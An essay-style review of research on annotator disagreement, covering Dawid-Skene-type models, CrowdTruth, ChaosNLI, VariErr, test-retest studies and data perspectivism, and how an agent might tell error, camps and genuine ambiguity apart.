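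In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) ran the model on two datasets of conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe. One had at least 58 ratings per conversation and the other at least 104. Kohli drew between 3 and 20 ratings per conversation, and 92 percent of conversations in the first dataset and 98 percent in the second got a label with a probability above 0.99.

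The estimated error tables help explain this. By these estimates, annotators recognised unsafe conversations 78 to 83 percent of the time but safe ones only 50 to 61 percent of the time, which is not much better than guessing. So the fitted model attributes much of the disagreement about "safe" conversations to incompetence. If every annotator had roughly these rates, about 80 percent of a large panel would vote "unsafe" on an unsafe conversation and about 45 percent would on a safe one, so a 60 to 40 vote for "unsafe" would count as evidence that the conversation was safe. In this model, "truly safe" means little more than belonging to the group of conversations that fewer people object to.

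Kohli measured the damage by how far the model's probabilities were from the full panel's vote shares, and concedes that this is unfair to the model if each conversation has one true label. The experiment therefore can't show that the minority was right, but it does show that this model can assign a label near-certain probability even when panelists disagree a great deal. An agent therefore can't use the model's confidence to decide which cases are settled.

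One improvement is to let cases differ in difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which sets the probability of a correct answer at 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the case is. As β approaches zero, every annotator's accuracy approaches 50 percent, so a split no longer has to imply that the annotators have low ability. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) add difficulty and two other properties of cases because they find that the original model doesn't reproduce the distribution of real ratings.

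But these models still assume that a hard case has a correct answer, which people often fail to find. *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (2021) notes that this family of models assumes a single true label per case, and contrasts it with label distribution learning, in which the truth is a distribution over labels. That approach preserves the proportion of people who gave each answer but doesn't explain why they disagreed.

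### Three explanations of a 60/40 split

Imagine that the agent asks a large number of people about one comment, gets one answer from each, and finds that 60 percent say yes. At least three situations could produce this count:

- Error: everyone should say yes, but each person has a 40 percent chance of answering wrongly.
- Two camps: 60 percent have a settled view that the comment is abusive, 40 percent have a settled view that it isn't, and nobody slips.
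- Both acceptable: everyone thinks that either answer would be reasonable and, if forced to choose, says yes 60 percent of the time.

For n people drawn at random, the probability of exactly k yes answers is C(n, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ in all three situations, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Because the formula is the same, no count can favour one explanation over another. An agent that began 80 percent confident that the cause was error should still be 80 percent confident after a million answers. The share of yes answers is also 60 percent in a mixed population where 20 percent of people firmly say yes and everyone else tosses a fair coin.

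When different accounts of the world predict exactly the same data, statisticians call it an identification problem. Dawid and Skene's model had a version of this problem, because they did not prove that the answers determine the error tables. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), later work found conditions under which the answers do determine them, though the question remained unclear for versions of the model that add case difficulty. Those proofs assume that each case has one true label, so they can't be used to defend that assumption.

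The agent should act differently under each of the three explanations. If the disagreement comes from error, it should record the comment as abusive. If there are two camps, it has to ask whether both views are admissible. If everyone finds both answers acceptable, there is no minority to overrule, and the case is a good candidate for "undetermined".

Uma, Almanea and Poesio (2022) report in *Scaling and Disagreements* that the best method of learning from disagreement seems to depend on features of the dataset, such as its noise level. This suggests that it matters why people split. Kang and Mussmann (2026) hold in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* that when annotators split 6–4 on whether a comment is toxic, either classification is defensible. They weight a mistake by the absolute value of log((yes + 1)/(no + 1)), so a mistake on a 10–0 comment counts about seven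 times as much as one on a 6–4 comment.

With these costs, one classifier of online comments had an error rate of 5.3 percent but incurred only 1.8 percent of the maximum possible cost, so most of its mistakes were on comments that had divided people. But if the 6–4 split came from error, one of the two classifications was wrong, and the classifier is penalized less for failing where people also fail. Kang and Mussmann claim only that approximate costs are better than treating all mistakes alike. That claim is easier to defend than their remark about 6–4 splits.

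### What more answers change

An agent that has asked 20 people a yes-or-no question is uncertain in two ways. It has too few answers to know the exact share of the population that would say yes, which is often called epistemic uncertainty. Even if it knew that share, it couldn't be sure what the next person would say, because people's answers vary. This is often called aleatoric uncertainty.

If a share p of the population would say yes, the standard error of an estimate of p from n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 0.6, the usual 95 percent margin is about 21 percentage points for 20 people, 10 points for 100, and 1 point for 10,000. The margin shrinks because each new answer adds information about p, but p itself doesn't move towards 0 or 1. Even after 10,000 answers, the best guess about the next person is "yes", which is wrong 40 percent of the time.

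The distinction doesn't affect a prediction about a single answer, as with the two-headed or two-tailed coin, but it matters once new evidence arrives. Suppose the agent starts by treating every value of p as equally likely. After 12 yes answers out of 20, it should put the chance of another yes at 59 percent, and after 600 out of 1,000, at 60 percent. If ten more people all say no, the first estimate drops to 41 percent and the second only to 59 percent. An agent that stores only "about 0.6" can't tell whether asking more people is worthwhile.

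Small panels can also hide a split altogether. Three people drawn from a population that divides 60 to 40 will all agree 28 percent of the time. Kohli examined this effect using 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged how the second sentence relates to the first. The amount of disagreement among three randomly chosen answers per pair had a correlation of only 0.44 with the amount among all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with ten answers and 0.85 with 20.

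Kohli then trained language models on these smaller sets of answers. The table gives the improvement over training on majority labels, as a percentage of the improvement from training on all 100 answers.

| Answers per pair | Matching people's vote shares | Telling which pairs divide people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The first 50 answers provide most of the benefit, although people remain as divided as before. The exact numbers probably won't carry over to other tasks, as Kohli warns, but an agent that wants to find contested comments evidently needs many more than three answers to each. This also assumes that the new answers come from the same population. If the agent recruits only roofers, a larger sample will only make its estimate of roofers' opinions more precise.

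### Data that can separate the explanations

To find out why people split, the agent needs to know more about each person than one answer. Let qᵢ be the chance that person i says yes to this comment if asked afresh. The variance of the answers then divides into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of qᵢ between people + average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) within people

Suppose answers split 60/40, and let qᵢ be the probability that person i gives the majority answer. The total variance in the answers is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If there are two camps, every qᵢ is 0 or 1, and all of the variance is between people. If the cause is random error, or if everyone accepts both answers, every qᵢ is 0.6, and all of the variance is within people. One answer from each person lets us estimate the total variance, but not how much of it is between people and how much is within them.

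Four kinds of data can help. The table below shows what we would expect from the first three under the simplest version of each explanation.

| | Same person, same comment, asked twice | Same person, two similar comments | Answers the person would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 52% answer the same | 52% answer the same | only yes |
| Two camps | 100% answer the same | 100% answer the same | only yes for 60%, only no for 40% |
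| Both acceptable | 52% answer the same | 52% answer the same | yes and no |

The 52 percent is 0.6² + 0.4², the chance that two independent answers match. Asking the same people again can therefore distinguish two camps from the other explanations, provided that people don't just remember what they said. It can't distinguish error from a case where both answers are acceptable, because people who slip at random and people who don't mind which answer they give will both change their answers.

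Tracking who gave each answer across many cases provides similar evidence without asking anyone the same question twice. If the same people keep defending sarcasm about someone's work, they probably share a view. Identities also help to find careless annotators, who will mislabel threats and thank-you notes as well as sarcastic replies. Dawid and Skene's model uses identities, but it assumes that annotators' answers are independent given the true label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption. Two camps of annotators violate it, because members of a camp will tend to give matching answers even among comments with the same supposed true label. An agent can test for this remaining agreement, but annotators who share a mistake will produce it too.

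The third kind of data is the response set, which is all the answers that one person considers reasonable. It comes closest to separating all three explanations, because only someone who finds both answers acceptable should list both.

The fourth is people's reasons, which matter most when errors aren't random. If 40 percent of people think the roofer really is a surgeon, they will say no every time, including to similar comments, and accept no other answer. They would look like a camp in the table, but their explanations would reveal the misreading, and they would presumably change their answers once someone corrected it.

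### Dividing the variance

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, extend this idea from one case to a whole dataset. They borrow from psychology and survey research, where a measured value is a true value plus error. For an annotator i who judges case j on occasion t, they divide the error into three parts:

error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here βⱼ is the difficulty of the case, ρᵢ is a stable tendency of the annotator, such as strictness, and σᵢⱼₜ is whatever varies from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness. The second version of the model replaces the single true value μⱼ with a personal one for each annotator, μⱼ + δᵢⱼ. The term δᵢⱼ is an interaction between annotator and case, and is large when a particular person consistently sees a particular case differently from others. If annotators form two camps on the roofing reply, the camps differ mainly in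 δᵢⱼ.

The case study uses 500 pairs of sentences from the VariErr dataset. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and its explanation made sense, without being told whose they were. This gave 7,710 judgements, with a record of who made each one and whose work they were judging.

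In the first of their three models, Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus label as an error. The odds of error varied most between cases (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) and next most between annotators (0.30). The odds were about nine times higher for ambiguous cases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a case was classed as ambiguous if the annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so the predictor and the errors come from the same disagreements.

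In the second model, a label counts as an error if the annotator later rejected their own explanation for it. The error rate barely varied between cases (0.05) but varied a lot between annotators (1.19). By these estimates, a typical annotator rejected about 7 percent of their own explanations, and an annotator one standard deviation above that rejected about 21 percent. The odds that annotators would reject their own explanations were about a third lower on ambiguous cases. This fits the idea that many minority answers are considered views, since we would expect people to reject their explanations for careless mistakes.

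The third model predicts whether a judge will approve a label. It is their main test of whether the annotators share a single truth.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of these four |
|---|---|---|
| Case | 0.94 | 40% |
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| Author of the label | 0.02 | 1% |
| Pairing of author and judge | 0.23 | 10% |

If there is one shared truth, Chew and colleagues expect the case variance to be far larger than the others. If truth is individual, they expect the variances for authors and pairings to be far larger than the case variance. They conclude that individual truths describe this dataset better and that a single shared truth is harder to defend, but they call their results evidence towards human label variation, not proof.

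The estimates seem to support a weaker conclusion. The variance for cases doesn't dominate, which counts against the simplest single-truth account. But it is four times the variance for pairings and nearly 50 times the variance for authors, so the data don't match the pattern expected for individual truths either. Differences in the judges' strictness account for the most variance, and a judge who approves fewer explanations overall doesn't necessarily disagree with the others about what a particular sentence means.

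The variance for pairings is the best evidence of shared viewpoints, but it comes from only four people. In four of the 16 pairings, someone is judging their own explanations, so a habit of approving one's own work could produce some of that variance. Chew and colleagues add that two annotators may agree because they use the same faulty shortcut or had the same training, and that a division between experts and novices would look much like a division between viewpoints.

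The approach also assumes that the effects add up on the log-odds scale and that enough annotators judge enough of the same cases to distinguish a hard case from a strict annotator. Separating δᵢⱼ from momentary inattention requires the same person to judge the same case more than once, but the study's two "trials" are two ways of scoring one original answer. The study uses the pairing of author and judge as a substitute for a direct estimate of δᵢⱼ.

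Case variance can also predominate in a dataset full of borderline cases. If everyone finds both answers acceptable for some comments and only one for others, the variation will be between comments, not between people. Chew and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of one shared truth that is sometimes hard to see, so such a dataset could pass the test for a single truth.

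## Asking many people, and asking the same people again

Four annotators are too few to show whether a split would persist in a larger panel. Researchers have tested this by giving the same cases to dozens or hundreds of people, and a few have also asked the same person about the same case again. An early source for this work is CrowdTruth, a method of collecting labels that treats disagreement as information. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) introduced the ideas behind it by arguing against seven "myths" about annotation.

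The first two myths are that every case has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. The others, most of which stem from these two, are that detailed guidelines help, that one annotator per case is enough, that experts do better than lay people, that all examples are equally good, and that labels stay valid forever.

Much of the evidence comes from medical sentences in which annotators had to name the relation between two marked terms. In one, patients given gadolinium agents show signs of a disease. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and both seem reasonable. In another example, annotators had to follow a guideline that geographic relations are static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the capital counts as placing her in it. The guideline produces agreement on an answer that many readers would reject.

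Medical experts were no more accurate than the crowd (79 percent against 81). The experts tended to mark a relation they knew to be true even if the sentence didn't express it. The comparison is a little awkward for Aroyo and Welty, since measuring accuracy assumes there is a correct label.

Aroyo and Welty's examples show that a disagreement can reveal a fault in the labels or the instructions, which a single merged label would hide. The examples don't require their conclusion that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. The experts were apparently answering a question about medicine and the crowd a question about a sentence, and each question could have a definite answer.

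### Scoring cases, annotators and labels together

Annotators can disagree because a case is unclear or because one of them is careless, so CrowdTruth jointly estimates how clear each case is and how careful each annotator is. For each annotator and case, it makes a list with a 1 for every label the annotator chose and a 0 for the rest. The similarity of two annotators on a case is the cosine of the angle between their lists. If each chose only one label, the similarity is 1 when the labels match and 0 otherwise.

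Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, define three main scores, all between 0 and 1:

- The case score is the average similarity between pairs of annotators on that case. Each pair's weight is the product of the two annotators' scores.
- The annotator score multiplies two averages: the annotator's similarity to each other annotator, and to everyone else's combined answers. Cases with high scores count for more.
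- The label score measures how likely a second annotator is to choose a label for a case if a first annotator has chosen it, again with weights for cases and annotators.

Every score starts at 1, and the procedure recalculates them all until they stop changing. This resembles Dawid and Skene's method, but there is no hidden true label.

Suppose five people judge whether three comments are abusive.

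| | Cleo | Dev | Eve | Finn | Gita |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Thank-you note | no | no | no | no | no |
| Roofing reply | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

Six of the ten pairs agree about the threat, all ten about the thank-you note, and four about the roofing reply, so the initial case scores are 0.6, 1 and 0.4. Eve, Finn and Gita have each been in the minority once, but Gita disagreed about a clearer case. If we use the case scores as weights and leave the label scores at 1, Gita's annotator score is 0.38, Eve's and Finn's are 0.66, and Cleo's and Dev's are 0.76. Weighting by these annotator scores raises the threat's case score to 0.73 and leaves the roofing reply's close to 0.4. The method therefore attributes the disagreement about the threat to Gita and the disagreement about the roofing reply to the comment.

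*Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes the same effect in a panel of 20, where an annotator who disagrees with the other 19 loses far more than one on either side of an even split. That seems right for a threat, but it is a problem if the lone annotator has a considered view.

Suppose 4 of 20 annotators never count sarcasm as abuse and the other 16 always do. On sarcastic comments, each of the four agrees with only 3 of the 19 others, or 16 percent. Someone who tossed a coin would agree with about half, and so would get a higher agreement score than this principled minority.

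Aroyo and Welty want to call annotators low quality only if they consistently disagree with the crowd and don't generally agree with anyone else. They also drop the least clear sentences before scoring annotators. But CrowdTruth averages each annotator's agreement with all the others, and that average can't show that four people always agree among themselves. An agent that uses CrowdTruth should check how often each pair of annotators agrees before it discounts anyone.

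Aroyo and Welty found that the overall distribution of labels was the same with 20 annotators per sentence as with 30, but different with ten. In further experiments, they found that at least 15 annotators were needed. However, the published comparison adds up the answers to 30 sentences, so the results for individual sentences may be less stable than the total.

### Fifty or a hundred answers to each case

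The best-known evidence that disagreement lasts comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) showed each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets to 50 people, who moved a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After removing unreliable annotators and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

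Ratings on a slider show how answers are spread along a scale, which a yes-or-no count can't. If everyone is estimating the same true value with some random error, the ratings should form a single peak around it. Two clusters would suggest that people are doing two different things.

To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, and the other was a mixture that could use several curves with different centres and weights if they fitted the ratings better. They then compared how probable each model made the unseen ratings, and averaged the results over ten random divisions of the data. An extra curve that had only fitted noise would tend to make the mixture's predictions of the unseen ratings worse.

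For most pairs, one curve was enough. About 20 percent had a second curve with a weight above 0.2, and more than two substantial curves were rare. The extra curves generally helped predict the unseen ratings, so they weren't an accident of who happened to answer. In one divided case, people differed over whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

The 20 percent isn't a general rate of lasting splits, because Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tried to balance the sample across the datasets' labels. A shared misreading could also produce a second cluster, so we can't infer the cause from the cluster alone.

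They also tested whether missing context caused the disagreement. They made new cases by replacing a word in a Wikipedia sentence with a related one, such as its opposite. Annotators judged the two words alone, the two sentences, or the new sentence after a full paragraph. Disagreement increased with context. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, people broadly agreed that "boating" might or might not involve "picnicking", but disagreed once they had read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal.

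Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this part exploratory, partly because longer texts are more tiring to judge. Tiredness should spread the ratings out without producing clusters. The benefit of the extra curves roughly doubled from words to sentences but didn't change significantly from sentences to paragraphs, so tiredness could explain much of the last increase in variance. The paragraphs also weren't chosen to answer the annotators' questions. Telling annotators that the roofer and the replier are old friends might have a very different effect from showing them more of the forum.

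Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 answers per case. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 4,645 cases, made up of the 3,113 sentence pairs that Kohli later used and 1,532 short stories for which annotators chose the more likely of two explanations. For the sentence pairs, they picked cases on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

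Some of those splits disappeared. Three of the original five annotators thought that if a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, it follows that she is listening to music. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 said that it might or might not be true. For another pair, annotators judged whether someone gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety". The original five also split three to two, but the 100 new annotators split 50 to 50. An agent with only the original five answers for each pair could not have known which one was contested.

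Nie and colleagues screened out careless annotators with questions on which an earlier panel had been almost unanimous. About 40 percent of applicants for the sentence-pair task failed the entry test. Those who passed kept getting such questions as they worked, and their accuracy levelled off at around 92 percent. An error rate of 8 percent can't turn a clear case into an even split, although people may well make more mistakes on harder cases.

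They then collected another 100 answers per case from a separate group of people, for 200 cases from each of the three sources. The two groups' distributions were very similar, only 0.04 to 0.07 apart on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the maximum distance. A distribution that gave every label equal probability was 0.30 to 0.38 away from the human answers. Yet the two groups' majority answers differed in 14 percent of cases from one source, 6 percent from another and 3 percent from the third. Storing the proportions would therefore give an agent a more stable record than storing only the majority answer, which might change in the next poll.

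Nie and colleagues set no threshold for a lasting split, so their study doesn't give a percentage to compare with the 20 percent above. It also doesn't show why people split. The instructions told annotators who were unsure to choose the best category, and warned them that software would estimate their accuracy. Some unsure annotators may have guessed what the others would say.

Disagreement is persistent if it remains after we remove slips, clarify the instructions, supply missing context and ask more people. These two studies made good progress on removing slips and asking more people, began to address missing context, and didn't test clearer instructions. The claim that much disagreement persists comes from these studies, but they don't settle whether it is true.

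Later work has found a similar pattern in datasets of human preferences, which developers use to train language models. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite an analysis of two such datasets by Zhang and colleagues. More than 30 percent of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were due purely to annotation error. The main qualifications concern what causes the disagreement. In Chew and colleagues' variance estimates, for instance, differences in strictness accounted for a large part of the disagreement among their four annotators.

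### How much of the disagreement to keep

Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile distinguish a weak and a strong form of data perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect several answers per case but may merge them into one label before training a system. Strong perspectivists keep the answers separate throughout, including when they evaluate the system. Plank's view is close to the strong form, since she wants researchers to take human label variation into account in data, modelling and evaluation.

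Xu and colleagues, including Plank, go further and call preserving variation an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values. In a systematic review of research from 2020 to 2025, Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual notion of ground truth rests on a "positivistic fallacy" that treats disagreement as technical noise.

The weak form requires only that minority answers sometimes carry information, which the studies above support well. The strong form also requires that people who train or test systems would lose something useful by merging the answers. The claim that preservation is an end in itself is a moral one, and no experiment with labels could establish it.

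Critics object that perspectivism can preserve careless or prejudiced answers. If one annotator in a panel of 20 believes that women who speak in public deserve the insults they get, and marks those insults as "not sexist", that annotator's label makes up 5 percent of the recorded answer.

One reply is that perspectivists don't want to keep every annotation. Xu and colleagues exclude annotation errors, which they hope to reduce through better training, guidelines and interfaces, but they admit that errors are hard to tell from variation in practice. The reply also deals only with carelessness. The prejudiced annotator hasn't misread anything and would stand by the answer on review.

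Another reply is to choose the annotators more carefully. Xu and colleagues recommend defining the target population first and then recruiting people to represent it, as in a survey. Such a panel will also represent whatever prejudices the population has. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, show how much the choice of annotators can matter. They wanted native speakers to judge sexism in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan comments. At first they accepted anyone who lived in the right country, and some participants' answers diverged markedly from the rest. They then required nationality, country of birth and residence all to match. This made sense for a study of particular communities, but it meant that the researchers had partly decided which perspectives to preserve before anyone labelled the final dataset.

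The most convincing reply is that recording an answer doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court that issues a binding majority ruling and publishes the dissents. The majority can be prejudiced too, and if only its label is kept, nobody can check who was overruled. But perspectivism alone doesn't determine which of the preserved answers the forum should count, just as supervaluationism alone doesn't determine which precisifications are admissible.

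### Asking the same person again

A large panel shows how answers vary across people, but each person could also answer differently on another day. In 1978 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people whether various things belonged to everyday categories, and later asked the same people again. People mostly agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers about clear members and clear non-members, but they disagreed with one another about the items in between and often changed their minds. The judgements about whether an elevator is a vehicle fit this pattern.

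People change their minds mostly about borderline cases, which helps us tell vagueness from carelessness. People who apply a vague word carefully should waver only near its boundary, whereas careless annotators contradict themselves as readily about clear cases, such as threats, as about borderline ones, such as sarcasm. So when an agent asks someone about a disputed case again, it should also repeat some clear cases to that person for comparison.

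In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026) study webcam images of Mount Fuji, which three annotators sorted by how visible the mountain is: perfect, clear, cloudy or obscured. One of the three labelled 2,010 images in May 2025 to serve as a reference. When the same person labelled 232 of these again in August, 54 percent of the exact labels changed.

That number probably exaggerates the wavering. The May labels had only the four visibility classes, but annotators in the later campaign could also mark an image as "bad", meaning unusable. Only 161 of the 232 images had a visibility class both times. If the other 71 were counted as changes, as they presumably were, then about 54 of the 161 images, or a third, moved from one visibility class to another.

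Most of the changes in label were also small. Of the 161 images, 94 percent stayed within one class of their first label, and 89 percent stayed on the same side of the line between good visibility (perfect or clear) and poor visibility (cloudy or obscured). We would expect this from someone who divides a continuous scale at slightly different points on different days. The coarser question usually has a stable answer, so it would be wrong to conclude that the mountain's visibility is undetermined. Similarly, an agent might find that annotators can't reliably rate the roofing reply on a four-point scale of abuse but can agree on whether to remove it.

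Other people disagreed with the reference labels more systematically. Their votes matched the exact class 49 percent of the time and the good-or-poor grouping 90 percent of the time. When the reference label was "cloudy", 59 percent of votes were for "obscured" and 21 percent for "cloudy". Bible and colleagues found this confusion in every session and in every annotator with more than 30 votes on reference images. So in addition to any wavering, the annotators seem to have placed the line between "cloudy" and "obscured" differently from the reference annotator.

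Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators changed their answers much less often. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled the comments in that dialect, and they were not unanimous on 34.1 percent of the 6,731 comments. The researchers also repeated 96 comments from earlier batches, about 32 per dialect. On average, annotators gave the same answer as before on 93.4 percent of them.

We can estimate how much of the disagreement this wavering explains. Suppose all three annotators have the same probability q of calling a comment sexist, and answer independently each time. An annotator who judges the comment twice contradicts the first answer with probability 2q(1 − q), and three annotators disagree with probability 3q(1 − q), which is one and a half times as high whatever q is. With a self-contradiction rate of 6.6 percent, wavering should leave about 10 percent of comments contested, but the actual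 share is more than three times that.

The rest would have to come from steady differences between people. The three Moroccan annotators, for instance, labelled between 33 and 55 percent of comments as sexist. All nine annotators labelled at least 95 percent of the clear test comments correctly, so Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that the annotators have different thresholds for sexism. The estimate depends on a small number of repeats, though. If few of those repeats were contested comments, the annotators may change their labels on contested comments more than 6.6 percent of the time.

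A person who wavers gives a different answer about the same comment the second time. They may have slipped, they may have no clear boundary for the concept, or they may have changed their standard. A third round of judgements would help identify a changed standard, because someone who has changed it permanently should repeat their second answers. When two people steadily disagree, each seems to have a different basis for their answer, such as a value, a reading of the question or a piece of context.

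If most of the 20 annotators are consistent about clear comments but change their minds about the roofing reply, that would be fairly direct evidence of vagueness. If the same eleven keep saying yes and the same nine keep saying no, the agent should find out why they disagree before it considers calling the case undetermined. The cause could be hidden context or a shared misreading, which repeating the question can't reveal by itself.

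### A hard boundary or a tired annotator

Annotators can also get worse over a long project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three native speakers of Setswana who labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 92 in the first of seven batches to 60 in the last, where 100 is full agreement. With five labels, this means that two annotators agreed about 94 percent of the time in the first batch and 68 percent in the last.

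Confusion between "negative" and "neutral" persisted throughout. Pairs of annotators split between these labels 1,448 times, more than three times as often as between "positive" and "neutral", the next most common split. Abdulmumin and colleagues explain that Setswana speakers often comment on politics indirectly or ironically, which makes it hard to tell a statement of fact from a criticism. The annotators already had a written rule that factual statements about bad events are neutral and explicit criticism is negative, but it evidently didn't cover irony well enough.

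The later decline looks different, because Abdulmumin and colleagues report that confusion spread across all pairs of labels in the last three batches. This pattern is unlikely if the only problem is a vague line between two labels. The researchers found no sign that the tweets themselves explained the decline, since agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length or with how confidently software had identified its language. They attribute the decline to reduced engagement and to annotators spreading their work over more and more days.

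Their evidence for this is suggestive. The average run of identical consecutive labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, which they take as a sign that annotators were labelling on autopilot. But labels drawn at random in the final dataset's proportions would give an average run of about 1.6, and a batch with more tweets of one kind would give longer runs even if the annotators were careful.

Timing had the strongest association with agreement. Agreement was 98 when all three annotators labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 65 when they were more than a day apart. The gaps were longest in the later batches, when students also had deadlines and exams, so it is hard to separate the effects of timing and tiredness. I would also be cautious about treating 98 as the natural level of agreement.

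Three people who label the same tweet within the same minute may be working side by side and could influence one another even if the software hides their answers.

The two patterns also overlap. Splits between "negative" and "neutral" became more frequent in the later batches, so some of them probably come from fatigue and not from the language. The early batches better show how hard that boundary is for attentive annotators. Abdulmumin and colleagues predict that the same tweets would get much higher agreement under a better schedule, but they didn't have the tweets relabeled. Giving rested annotators a few hundred late tweets mixed with early ones would test the prediction. Any negative-or-neutral splits that remained would be much better candidates for "undetermined" than the ones in the original data.

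## Asking for reasons, adding context and letting people discuss

Even a rested annotator can misread a sentence, and someone who misreads it the same way every time will seem to have a settled view. Asking for reasons can reveal the mistake. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to separate errors from defensible answers. Chew and colleagues later used its dataset, VariErr, to divide up the variance.

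### Explaining an answer and judging it later

VariErr's four annotators labelled each of 500 sentence pairs as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral, and could choose more than one label. They explained each choice and later judged everyone's explanations, including their own.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues keep a label if at least one of the people who chose it approves their own explanation in the second round. Otherwise, they count the label as an error. If two or more labels remain for a case, they treat the difference as human label variation.

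In one case, the first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece. The second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. The annotators gave all three labels:

- One chose entailment and wrote only "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." All four later rejected this, including its author.
- Two chose neutral, because the text gives a low price but no maximum. All four approved both explanations.
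- One chose contradiction, because the text says 5 or 6 cents and not $5. Two of the others approved this explanation, but its author no longer did.

Only the neutral label remains. The entailment label looks like a simple mistake, but the contradiction label is harder to classify. The annotator who chose it had just read the explanations for neutral and may have realised that a low minimum doesn't rule out a high maximum. If that annotator had stood by the explanation, the label would have counted as valid variation, so whether it was an error depended on one person's willingness to back down.

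Weber-Genzel and colleagues also checked which explanations at least two of the other three annotators approved. Contradiction remains when only those explanations are kept. The table shows what remains after each test, with agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (full agreement).

| | Different labels, all cases | Labels per case | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
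| Approved by an author | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Approved by the other annotators | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The authors judged 129 of the 878 labels (14.7 percent) to be errors. A case can have at most three labels, so at least 125 of the 500 cases kept more than one label once those were removed. Every case came from a collection that had already divided annotators, so this isn't a general rate.

The third row has the highest agreement partly because it leaves out explanations that most of the panel rejected. That brings back the majority vote, applied to explanations instead of labels. Annotators often stood by explanations that the others rejected. Of the 153 explanations for "neutral" that failed at least one of the two tests, 92 failed only because the other annotators rejected them.

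Self-review may undercount errors, because someone who has misunderstood the task will probably approve their own explanation. The rule also makes popular labels less likely to count as errors. Annotators failed to approve about 11 percent of their own explanations. If these failures were independent, a label chosen by one person would count as an error 11 percent of the time, but a label chosen by all four would count as one less than once in 5,000 cases.

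### Can software find the errors?

A two-round procedure takes a lot of work, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could find the errors after the first round. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. One method, Datamaps, trains a language model on the labels and ranks as most suspicious those to which the model keeps giving a low probability. Another used GPT-4 to read the explanations and estimate how likely each was to make sense.

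| Method | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|
| Random order | 15 |
| Datamaps | 24 |
| Votes of 100 people | 35 |
| GPT-4 | 46 |
| Approvals by the other annotators | 47 |

GPT-4 did almost as well as the other annotators on this measure, though clearly worse over the whole ranking. But its other 54 suspects were all labels that an author still approved, and at least 43 of them came from cases with more than one valid label. An agent that deleted all 100 of GPT-4's suspects would have removed more defensible answers than errors. Newer models may do better, but they would still be predicting which explanations people take back, which isn't quite the same as finding mistakes.

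The table suggests that a few people's judgements of reasons may be worth more than 100 votes. But the comparison favours the small panel, because the same four people decided what counted as an error when they reconsidered their judgements.

### Answering an objection

VariErr's annotators could read one another's reasons, but nobody asked them to respond. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) asked some workers to justify their answers, then showed these arguments to workers who had answered differently and let them change their answers.

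The question was whether a sentence states that a person lived in a place. The official guidelines contain some surprising rules. For example, anyone who has held national office in a country counts as having lived there, so a sentence that mentions President Bush and his secretary of state can establish that he lived in the United States. Drapeau and colleagues picked 20 sentences that earlier annotators had found especially difficult.

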